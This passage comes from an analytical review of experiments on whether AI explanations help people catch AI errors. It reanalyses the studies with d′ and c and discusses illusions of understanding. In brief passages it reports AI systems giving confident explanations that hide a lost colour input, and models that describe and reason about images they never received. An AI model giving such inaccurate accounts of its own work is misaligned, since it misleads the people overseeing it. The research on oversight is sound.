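The values of d′ and c in the table follow from the published acceptance rates.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
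| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

(The accuracy figures come from a separate calculation in the paper and differ slightly from what H and F imply, which is 53.1% for the answer alone.)

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People with the full reasoning text were as accurate as people with two-sided arguments, and their d′ was slightly higher. Every type of explanation gave a higher d′ than the answer alone. The researchers also describe two-sided arguments as the only condition in which people both accepted more right answers and rejected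 more wrong ones, but people given the summary did the same, by smaller margins.

Palod and colleagues also say in their introduction that explanations increased false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In their results, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, and ranged from 40.9% to 43.9% in the other groups. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge. That may explain why people did badly with the answer alone, but false trust was still lower with explanations, contrary to the claim in the introduction.

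The one-sided argument comes closest to what they describe, because it produced the strongest tendency to accept answers. But most of the extra acceptance was of right answers. Acceptance rose by 13.6 points for right answers and by 3.8 points for wrong ones.

Two-sided arguments stood out because they left people's overall willingness to accept the AI's answers almost unchanged. Compared with the full reasoning text, they led people to accept about seven fewer of every hundred wrong answers, but also about seven fewer of every hundred right ones. Half of the answers in this experiment were right, so people judged equally accurately with either format. If the AI were right 80% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would judge 69% of answers correctly with the reasoning text and 65% with two-sided arguments. Two-sided arguments would still be the better choice if accepting a wrong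 answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

Palod and colleagues cite evidence that the quality of a reasoning text is only loosely related to whether the answer is right. Even a loose relation is enough to modestly improve the judgement of people who can't solve the problem, if they trust answers less when the reasoning looks poor. Participants' ratings suggest that they did. When they said the reasoning text had helped them see how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

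These figures imply that people accepted about 84% of the wrong answers whose reasoning they found helpful, and only about 22% of the others. But people rated the explanations after judging the answers, and someone who has just rejected an answer has a reason to call its explanation unhelpful. The ratings may therefore partly reflect the decisions, which would weaken the case against explanations that people find helpful.

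Splitting the results by participants' familiarity with each problem gives another reason to doubt the advantage of two-sided arguments. The experiment was designed for people who could not solve the problems, and among participants who said they couldn't, the full reasoning text did best, with 58.9% accuracy against 56.7% for two-sided arguments. It also produced less false trust. Two-sided arguments did best among people who thought they might solve a problem given time, at 64.0%, and seeing no explanation did best among those who said they knew the answer at once, at 80.0%. These subgroups are too small for the differences to be strong evidence.

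### What so small a sample can show

The percentages for the answer alone and for two-sided arguments fit groups of 24 people better than groups of 25. If so, people who saw the answer alone accepted 52 of 96 wrong answers, and people who saw two-sided arguments accepted 45. This difference of seven judgements is the main evidence that two-sided arguments improve error detection. If the judgements are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a fall of 21 percentage points in acceptance of wrong answers to a rise of 7.

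The 14.6-point rise in acceptance of right answers with the reasoning text is more secure, with an interval from about 2 to 28 points. But it is the largest of several differences that one could have picked out, and the corresponding rise in d′, from 0.16 to 0.57, could still be due to chance. The gap in d′ between the reasoning text and two-sided arguments is only 0.04, and the data are compatible with a difference of half a point in either direction. All these intervals should be somewhat wider, because each person made several judgements. Half of the problems were also the same for everyone, so two wrong answers account for half of the evidence about error detection.

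The experiment can therefore rule out very large effects, such as reasoning texts that lead people to accept nearly every wrong answer, but it is too small to rank the types of explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 46.9%, researchers would need about 730 judgements of wrong answers in each group. With four wrong answers per person, that is more than 180 people per group, compared with the experiment's 25.

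SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes how another team backed away from a similar claim. Cohen and colleagues first called their paper *The Persuasion Paradox* and wrote that fluent explanations systematically increase reliance on AI. In August 2026 they posted a retitled revision that no longer used the word "persuasion". In their experiment with visual puzzles, students recovered from 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when they read its reasons and from 37.5% when they saw its probabilities instead. That gap is large, but the differences between the four groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .055). With 100 students, the experiment was too small to settle whether the reasons did harm.

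### Trust and agreement in code review

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) found that the explanations people trust most may not be the ones they agree with most, although the two should match if explanations work by persuading. They showed 34 people with programming experience nine real proposals for changing a Python program, each with a language model's recommendation to accept or reject it. For some changes, participants saw only the recommendation. For others, they also saw the model's comments. In the fullest version, the model added notes within the code and highlighted the lines that supported its comments.

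Participants trusted the fullest version most, rating it 3.99 out of 5, but they agreed with the AI most often when they saw only the comments (89.22%, consistent with 91 of 102 decisions). The bare recommendation got the lowest trust and the lowest agreement. Gao and colleagues suggest that more detail may have prompted programmers to question the AI. If so, the added detail gave them something to check, and this increased their trust in the system.

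Agreement alone can't confirm that the fullest explanation made programmers examine the code more carefully. A programmer who questioned and rejected the AI's advice made a mistake if the advice was right. Extra detail can also give readers more to object to, including things that don't affect whether the change is sound. Participants didn't take significantly longer with the fullest version, which is slightly surprising if they were checking the code more carefully.

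Participants most often cited the code's readability and correctness as reasons for their decisions. Some also cited agreement with the AI in every version except the bare recommendation, although people often followed that too. When the model supplied comments, some programmers evidently treated its opinion as a reason in itself. To find out which version best helps programmers catch errors, researchers would have to include some bad recommendations and count how often programmers reject them.

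### Long series of decisions

In nearly all of this research, the study design itself may encourage overreliance, because participants usually judge one case after another with little at stake and may stop paying attention. Zelun Tony Zhang, who also led the experiment with short biographies, examined this possibility with colleagues in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023). They compared study designs and found signs that the common ones encourage overreliance, though they described this as a first step.

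The objection is a good reason to doubt how much overreliance these experiments find, but a weaker reason to doubt what they show about explanations, because people who saw no explanation went through the same series of cases. If boredom raises acceptance of wrong answers by the same amount in both groups, the difference between them doesn't change. But boredom could affect the groups differently, since people who are tired of reading may skim long explanations and take their length as a sign that the answer is right.

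Some of the experiments are also too short for boredom to explain much. Palod and colleagues gave people eight problems and paid them for accuracy, yet every group accepted about half of the wrong answers. The screeners at MIT Solve made about 13 decisions each, on real proposals. Boredom may have played a larger part in Marusich and colleagues' experiment, where people judged 20 cases, although they learned after each one whether they had been right.

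Low motivation probably accounts for some overreliance. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, people asked for the AI's advice less, followed it less and answered more accurately. But even with these incentives, they declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

Many jobs that involve AI advice consist of long series of similar decisions. Content moderators, radiologists and people who screen grant applications may see hundreds of cases in a week, and most of the recommendations will be right. For them, a long experiment is more realistic than a short one. The objection is stronger for rare decisions with serious consequences, such as whether to have an operation, where a person has time and a strong reason to think carefully.

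### An experiment that could decide between the views

Few existing experiments include enough wrong answers to measure error detection well, and few separate what an explanation contains from how long and well written it is. A better experiment would use at least a hundred different wrong answers, so that no single convincing mistake could decide the result. Before it began, the researchers would tell a separate group of readers that each explanation contained an error, ask them to find it, and keep only the errors that most of them found. Otherwise, participants' failure to detect errors might only mean that the explanations were impossible to check.

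Each participant would be in one of four groups. The first would see only the answer. The second would see the answer with filler, which would be as long as a real explanation but would only restate the problem, without giving any argument. The third would see the answer with the model's own reasons. The fourth would see the same reasons after an editor had made the writing equally good for right and wrong answers, leaving every error in place. The accounts of how people use explanations lead to different predictions about how the other three groups would compare with the answer-only group.

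| How people use explanations | Filler | The model's own reasons | Edited reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| They check the argument | Little change | Fewer wrong answers accepted | Fewer wrong answers accepted |
| They respond to any reason | More right and wrong answers accepted | More right and wrong answers accepted | More right and wrong answers accepted |
| They judge by the writing | Depends on how well the filler reads | Fewer wrong answers accepted, if those read worse | No better at telling right from wrong |

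Participants would also mark the sentence that made them reject an answer. This would distinguish people who checked a wrong answer and found the error from those who marked a harmless sentence and may just have been suspicious. Participants could also say that they could not tell, since Marcoccia and colleagues' results suggest that AI advice changes how often people admit this. The researchers would run the experiment on more than one task, with both professionals and lay people, as a recent dermatology study did according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). If the best version differed between tasks, that would support the view that design determines the effect.

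Such a study would be large but feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 in d′, each group would have to judge about 1,250 right answers and 1,250 wrong ones. If each person judged six of each, that would take about 210 people per group, or 840 per task, and somewhat more to allow for differences between people.

With the problems in random order, the researchers could also test for complacency by comparing the groups on the first problem, before anyone had time to get bored. About 105 people in each group would start with a wrong answer, which is enough to detect a difference of around 19 percentage points in the share who accept it. To detect smaller differences, they would have to compare the first few problems with the last few. If explanations increased overreliance only towards the end, the cause would be the length of the series, and employers could reduce overreliance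 by giving people fewer cases at a time.

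## Whether feeling that one understands is a sign of understanding

People who read an explanation often say that they understand the AI better. On the checking view, this should be some evidence that they do, because someone who has compared a reason with the facts knows whether the two agree. On the persuasion view, the same feeling can follow an explanation of a wrong answer, or an empty explanation like those in the diet app. *Felt understanding* is the experience of having grasped why something is so, whether or not one has. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that understanding is not a sensation, and that the sense of understanding often fails to match actual understanding. The philosophers J. D. Trout, Henk de Regt and Stephen Grimm disagree about how far this sense can serve as evidence, but psychologists have measured how often it is wrong.

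### Rating, explaining and rating again

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, in which each step had to cause the next. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

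Their ratings fell by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49), according to a later estimate from two of the experiments. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion again in three preregistered studies with 607 people. Warning people about the test made the drop smaller but did not remove it, according to a passage from the original paper quoted in the blog post *the illusion of understanding* (Skeptophilia, 2015).

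Rozenblit and Keil also asked about facts, such as national capitals, the plots of films, and procedures, such as cooking pasta. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) report in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* that the drop in ratings was much smaller for facts and plots and absent for procedures. If people overrated themselves in general, or became modest whenever a researcher questioned them, their ratings should have fallen as far for capitals as for devices such as can openers.

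Rozenblit and Keil suggested several causes. People overrate how well they remember what they have seen. They can name the main parts of a device and mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. They don't know what a complete explanation would look like, whereas someone trying to recall the capital of Peru can tell at once whether they know it. They also rarely practise explaining things. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that people may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing its mechanism, since the question "How does this work?" can refer to either.

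Several of these mistakes are easy to make with an AI. A list of features next to a recommendation names the parts without showing how they combine, and a doctor who uses a diagnostic tool every day may only know how to operate it. But psychologists still disagree about why people overrate their knowledge. Gaviria and Corredor had found earlier that people do this more on topics they think they ought to know about. In their 2024 experiment with 255 students, believing they ought to know about a topic had no direct effect, and neither did doing a memory task while they rated themselves.

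### Doubts about things nobody had to explain

The usual account is that trying to explain a zipper reveals the gaps in one's knowledge of zippers. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having people rate their understanding of six things, explain one of them and then rate all six again. In two of the three experiments, a control group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything.

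| Fall in average rating, on a seven-point scale | The thing people explained | The five things they did not | Control group, all six things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: devices (240 people) | 0.39 | 0.54 | no control group |
| Experiment 2: devices (327 people) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Experiment 3: devices, natural events and economic issues (264 people) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

People became less sure that they understood zippers after trying to explain how snow forms. Thinking about snow can't have shown them a gap in their knowledge of zippers, so Meyers and colleagues suggest that failing to explain one thing makes people feel more ignorant in general. The control group's ratings of their understanding also fell, so part of the drop wasn't caused by explaining. In the third experiment, ratings for the thing people had explained fell only 0.06 points more than ratings in the control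 group, which is very little support for the usual account that trying to explain something reveals gaps in one's knowledge of it.

The contrast with facts and procedures can still hold, because someone who describes how to cook pasta mostly succeeds and so has no failure to generalise from. But this result means that a drop in felt understanding shows only that people have become more modest, and they may not have learned where their knowledge is thin. If a hospital asked its doctors to explain each AI diagnosis before accepting it, the doctors might become warier of right and wrong diagnoses alike. That would raise c, their reluctance to accept advice, without changing d′, their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

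### The subject, the output and the model's limits

People who say "I understand" when an AI is involved could be referring to any of at least three things, and researchers who ask for a single rating don't learn which one they meant.

| What a person might understand | Example from the chest X-rays | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The subject matter | What pneumonia looks like on an X-ray | Have them diagnose new patients without the AI |
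| This output | Which part of the image led the model to its diagnosis | Ask how the diagnosis would change if that part were different |
| The model's limits | That the model takes signs of old age for pneumonia | Have them pick out the cases it will get wrong |

A radiologist may know a lot about pneumonia but little about the model, while an engineer may understand the model but know little about pneumonia. Most explanations concern the model's output, but catching errors requires knowledge of the subject or the model's limits. A person who follows an explanation of one output may correctly feel that they understand the explanation, but mistake this for understanding the subject or the model's limits.

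### From single predictions to the whole model

Some of the researchers who had listed dark patterns of explainability looked for this mistake directly. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked people to imagine lending money through an online platform. A table showed 16 loan applications at a time, each with an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The AI was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees, and it was right on 83% of the applications held back for testing.

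The explanations used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result fairly among those who contributed to it. Each estimate started from 32%, the share of loans in the data that had gone wrong, and every fact about the applicant added or subtracted some percentage points:

predicted risk = 32% + the sum of the contributions

Having three or more dependents, for example, lowered one applicant's risk by 7 points. The table shaded facts red if they raised the risk and blue if they lowered it. People could sort the table, call up new applications and invent applicants to see what the AI would predict.

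Forty people, recruited through a university mailing list, took part while a moderator watched by video call. Another 107, all with degrees, took part online without supervision. On the rating scale, 1 meant being able to name the facts the model used, 4 meant understanding their relative importance, and 7 meant understanding the exact effect of each value and how the values interact.

| Average rating of one's own understanding, out of 7 | Supervised (40) | Unsupervised (107) |
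|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing 50 to 100 words on how the AI worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the AI's output for new applications | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how well they had predicted it | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Participants felt they understood the model better after exploring the explanations, but many became less sure once their understanding was examined. By the end, 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the unsupervised group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. Writing an account of the model was enough to make many supervised participants lower their ratings. They spent nearly 11 minutes on it. Unsupervised participants spent less than 7 minutes, and their ratings fell by 0.14, about as much as those of people who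 copied out a description of a bedroom. The unsupervised group noticed a problem only when they saw their results.

Both groups did poorly on eight questions about what the AI would predict. The supervised group got 2.85 right on average and the unsupervised group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The unsupervised participants were further from the right answers on average but more confident in their answers.

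Chromik and colleagues conclude that people overestimate the understanding they gain from explanations. Their figures support this, but most of the overestimate was there before people saw any explanations. The unsupervised group first rated themselves at 4.33, 0.69 points above their final rating, and the explanations added another 0.42. Everyone who took the prediction test had seen explanations, so the study can't show how much people learned from them. The final drop in ratings is also partly a reaction to a low mark, since anyone who hears that they got three answers out of eight is likely to rate themselves lower, whatever they felt before.

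The study is most useful for showing the step at which people go wrong. Each explanation was local, meaning it explained one prediction, and people had to work out the model's general behaviour themselves. An invented example shows why this is hard. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 80% for applicants who are self-employed and live in the country, and 20% for everyone else. A quarter of applicants fall into each of the four possible combinations of these two traits. The average risk is 35%, and the Shapley values are as follows.

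| Applicant | Predicted risk | Contribution of type of work | Contribution of place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, country | 80% | +22.5 | +22.5 |
| Self-employed, town | 20% | +7.5 | −22.5 |
| Employee, country | 20% | −22.5 | +7.5 |
| Employee, town | 20% | −7.5 | −7.5 |

Every row is correct and adds up to the right prediction. But someone who has seen only the top row will probably conclude that self-employment adds 22.5 points, and expect a risk of about 57.5% for self-employed people in general. The model actually predicts 20% for those in town, the same as for employees. No single row shows the model's rule, which is that the two facts matter only in combination. With seven facts about each applicant instead of two, a person would have to compare many rows to find such rules.

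Six participants who thought aloud made mistakes of this kind. The researchers report that all the participants realised that facts could interact but often misjudged how much. Some remembered a pattern such as "self-employed in rural areas are high risk" and missed another fact, such as gender, that also affected the prediction. Some assumed that if two dependents lowered the risk, more would lower it further, and called the AI illogical when they did not. They had understood the individual predictions but had no way of telling which ones were typical.

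### A system that could not see colour

An overseer may not need to predict a model's exact output, and it might be enough to know roughly what the model can't do. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations reveal even an obvious limit. They used AI systems that answer questions about pictures and give a reason for each answer. For half of the items, the systems received the picture in greyscale, while participants always saw it in colour and did not know about the change. The researchers kept only items that a system had answered correctly in colour and wrongly in greyscale.

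A system working from a grey picture wrongly said that the season was autumn, and explained that "the trees are green and the grass is dry". It had apparently guessed the colour of the trees, as such systems learn to do from text about trees. The explanation therefore did not reveal that the system lacked colour information, although it could have.

Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw explanations. Both groups rated the system's abilities from 1 to 5 for each item. The figures below are the published ratings for grey pictures, averaged over the four combinations of system and picture type.

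| Rated ability of systems that saw only grey | Answer alone | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising colours | 1.74 | 2.20 |
| Recognising shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 |
| Recognising materials | 1.88 | 2.52 |
| Understanding the scene | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Overall competence | 1.71 | 2.05 |

With explanations, people rated every ability higher, including the one the systems had lost. Sieker and colleagues call this an illusion of competence. The higher rating for colour, the lost ability, was clearly an error, but the higher rating for shapes may have been more accurate, because a grey picture still shows shapes. People rated colour below the other abilities, and the gap was slightly wider with explanations (0.37 points instead of 0.26), so the explanations may have helped them a little to locate the fault while making the system look better overall.

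The design also made the task harder for participants. Each of them judged a mixture of items from different systems, some in colour and some in grey, so they could not get to know one system and notice a pattern in its mistakes. The experiment therefore shows only that a single explanation did not expose the limit. That still counts against the hope of learning a model's limits from its explanations, because participants had the picture in front of them and could see that the answers were wrong. Newer systems have a similar fault. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that leading models write detailed descriptions and reasoning, including clinical findings, for images they were never given. In the most extreme case, a model came top in a standard test of questions about chest X-rays without access to any X-rays.

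### What people know once the AI has gone

An explanation can also damage a person's understanding of the subject, even when the AI's recommendation is right. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people to sort photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. After a short test, participants classified 12 buildings, either alone or with help from the language model GPT-4o. Of those with help, one group saw only the AI's answer, another also saw an explanation that fitted the style the AI had named, and a third saw the answer with an explanation that did not fit. Everyone then classified six new buildings alone and described each style in writing, and a language model marked the descriptions.

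| Average score, 40 people per group | With the AI | Afterwards, alone | Written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at any stage | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answer alone | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The evidence for the "misinformation effect" is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. On the later test, people who had seen incorrect explanations correctly classified about half a building fewer, on average, than people who had seen correct ones, a difference that is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .085). They did almost as well as people who had seen no explanations, and better than people who had worked without AI throughout. The clearest sign of harm is that their descriptions were worse than those of people who had seen only the AI's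 answers (p = .046).

Even a modest effect of this kind would matter, because the usual measures of acceptance and overreliance would miss it. They count someone who accepts a correct recommendation for a false reason as a success. If that person remembers the reason, they may later use it to judge a recommendation that is wrong. In this experiment, the harm could begin in the current case, since people given incorrect explanations also overruled correct advice more often than the other groups did.

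Scientists may make the same error on a larger scale. Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett argued in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that researchers who rely on AI tools may produce more while understanding less. They wrote that scientists may overestimate how deeply they understand a tool's output, and may mistake the questions the tools can handle for all the questions worth asking. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the problem will grow as answers become easier to get, because people tend to feel that they know whatever they can quickly look up. Both arguments are about what is likely to happen, and neither is based on measurements of how much scientists using AI understand.

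### When the feeling is a good guide

A person's feeling of understanding can be useful even if they overrate how much they understand. If everyone rates themselves a point too high, those with higher ratings may still understand more. Rozenblit and Keil, Meyers and colleagues, and Chromik and colleagues measured average falls in ratings, which are evidence that the ratings were too high. These falls don't establish whether the ratings put people, or cases, in the right order, and telling right recommendations from wrong ones depends on that order.

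The work on facts and procedures suggests that people judge their own understanding well when success has a clear end point and they have often found out whether they reached it. Checking a marked route through a maze has such an end point, but someone who reads that an applicant's type of work added 22.5 points to a risk has none and can stop whenever the number starts to seem reasonable. Felt understanding is therefore most trustworthy in tasks where explanations are easy to check, which gives some support to the checking view, and least trustworthy where people most need it.

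*The Curse of Expertise* found that more educated people accurately judged how well they could explain topics that were merely familiar to them, but overrated themselves on topics related to their own degree subject. Specialists reading an AI's explanation in their own field may overrate themselves in the same way, since they once learned to define all the terms. Gaviria and Corredor note in their review of earlier work that people who do well on puzzles where a hasty answer is usually wrong overrate their understanding less.

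### Testing people instead of asking them

A test can replace a rating, but it has to match the kind of understanding that the job requires. Researchers often ask people to predict what an AI will say. If the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, a user who knows the subject perfectly and expects the AI always to be right will predict 90 of its answers correctly without knowing where it fails. If half of the test cases are ones that the AI gets wrong, the same user scores 50%. This second test measures knowledge of the AI's limits, and it can be scored with d′ in the same way as decisions to accept or reject.

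Prediction tests can also force people to think about material they would skip when making their own judgements, as the experiment with photographs of meals suggested. Someone may do well on a test and then not use what they know when a recommendation comes with an explanation.

Asking people to explain the AI's output in their own words exposes false reasons, such as those Spitzer and colleagues' participants picked up. But explaining well and deciding well are different abilities. In that experiment, people who had seen correct explanations were the best at classifying buildings, while people who had seen only the AI's answers wrote slightly better descriptions. Testing only one of these abilities could lead an employer to choose the wrong people to oversee the AI, although the differences in this experiment were small.

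Overseers can't be tested on every decision, so they will usually have to rely on their own sense of whether they have understood the case. Tests could make that sense more accurate, but one session may not be enough. *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* found that a second session could break the illusion again, and more strongly than the first. After the loan experiment, 85% of the supervised participants and 69% of the unsupervised ones agreed that the procedure had helped them assess their own understanding. Those answers only report how participants felt, so to confirm them the researchers would have had to give a second test and check whether participants' ratings had moved closer to their scores.

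## Whether expertise, timing, feedback or opposing arguments restore error detection

Researchers have tried four remedies: giving explanations to experts, asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice, telling them afterwards whether the AI was right, and showing them the case for another answer. If explanations help people check the advice, readers who know the subject or have a reason to think carefully should get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but if explanations mainly persuade, these remedies should at best make people warier of everything the AI recommends.

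Each remedy has reduced overreliance in some experiment, but that doesn't mean it improved discrimination (d′). The best evidence of improved discrimination comes from experiments that make people think before they accept the AI's advice, though the improvement is modest.

### Laypeople looking at moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied both laypeople and doctors in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of each person's 12 photographs.

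Everyone saw the AI's answer and its confidence. All but one group also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret pictures. Overall, accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
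| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Types of assistance that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Written reasons had the largest effect in both cases, and they also produced the largest average gain because the AI was right five times out of six. The differences between the average gains could be due to chance, but the extra loss from written reasons when the AI was wrong was statistically significant (p = 0.035).

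A rough calculation suggests that the reasons made people more willing to accept the AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Suppose people started at 69.7% accuracy on both the images the AI got right and those it got wrong. With the answer alone, they would then have accepted 78.3% of right answers and 44.9% of wrong ones. With reasons, they would have accepted 83.1% and 51.4%. The reasons therefore barely change d′, which measures the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (0.91 without reasons, 0.92 with them). They lower c, which falls as people become more willing to accept, from −0.33 to −0.50. Other plausible starting points also leave d′ almost unchanged.

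At these rates, showing the AI's reasons leads to more correct judgements than showing its answers alone whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. With this AI, the reasons added roughly four correct judgements for each one lost. That is worthwhile only if the mistakes are about equally serious, and a missed melanoma can do far more harm than a false alarm. Most of the overall benefit of AI assistance came from people correctly judging harmless moles that they would otherwise have taken for cancer.

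Laypeople were also poor judges of the explanations. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and for how much it could support a diagnosis. When the AI was right, written reasons helped people more than heat maps or similar images, and this advantage was clearer among the explanations the dermatologists had rated as poor. A vague explanation contains little that a reader could find false, and Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

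Many of the misleading explanations were not plainly false either. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the reasons given included "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Irregular moles can have this shape without being cancerous, so checking the sentence against the photograph would not have revealed the mistake.

### Doctors with a harder task

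In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the AI, and using it raised that figure by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice changed their accuracy by about two points at most, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's errors.

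The figures don't establish this. The physicians were right in about one case in nine, so they had little accuracy to lose. If a physician would have written a wrong diagnosis anyway, accepting a different wrong diagnosis from the AI didn't change their accuracy. The laypeople chose between two answers and started near 70% accuracy, so accepting wrong answers could lower their accuracy much more. The results therefore cannot show which group was better at catching errors, and the researchers warn against comparing the two experiments directly.

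The physicians may simply have been reluctant to follow the AI. With its help, they put the correct diagnosis first in about 33% of cases, although the AI was right in about 79%. They therefore put the correct diagnosis first in at most about 42% of the cases the AI got right.

For a fairer comparison, the team gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. A lower general willingness to accept advice among the physicians would explain this difference, even if they were no better at spotting mistakes.

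The team also counted "deferential" participants, who got answers right only when the AI was right. They were more common among the students (p = 0.037), but this measure doesn't separate deference from ignorance. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each case would get both of two cases wrong 78% of the time, and so could count as deferential. This also affects the finding that deferential people did worse before they saw any advice, since people who know less are more likely to meet the definition whether or not they follow the AI.

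Written reasons made the physicians more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without the AI, and the benefit held even when the AI was wrong. Among laypeople, reasons for wrong answers had the opposite effect. A doctor who knows that a diagnosis is uncertain can order a test or ask a colleague, which could prevent harm even if the first diagnosis is no better. Written reasons raised the physicians' accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the AI's answer alone, though this difference could be due to chance.

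Lead author Orson Xu told Columbia DBMI that experts can evaluate an explanation against what they know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence. This is plausible and fits the checking view. Specialists may also gain more than general physicians. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists scored an average of 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. Thirty-four improved and 20 got worse. The score gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, so the dermatologists could not have raised it just by diagnosing cancer more often, but they could have done so by agreeing more often with a good AI.

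### Radiologists and the format of the advice

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of expertise because the researchers recorded how often experts followed right and wrong advice. They asked 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, to diagnose 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a brief answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

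The acceptance rates below are for correct diagnoses with correct explanations and incorrect diagnoses with incorrect explanations. d′ and c are calculated from these rates.

| Format | AI's accuracy | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 75% | 90.1% | 30.6% | 1.79 | −0.39 |
| Ranked list (first choice) | 65% | 87.7% | 80.0% | 0.32 | −1.00 |
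| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 90.8% | 30.4% | 1.84 | −0.41 |

These radiologists were far better at telling correct AI answers from wrong ones than participants in the used-car or exam-problem experiments. But the step-by-step reasons barely helped, since the radiologists did about as well with the brief answer.

Spitzer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. Radiologists who read these reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the brief answer. Much of the 7.2-point difference may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when the researchers asked it to reason step by step. The step-by-step reasons had no significant advantage when the team compared only cases where the AI was right in all three formats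 or wrong in all three. They still had a significant advantage in a different analysis, which adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct.

The radiologists' response to bad explanations is further evidence that they weren't checking the reasoning. When the AI was right but its step-by-step reasons contained errors, they followed it 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than when the reasons were correct. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the case and paid little attention to the argument for it.

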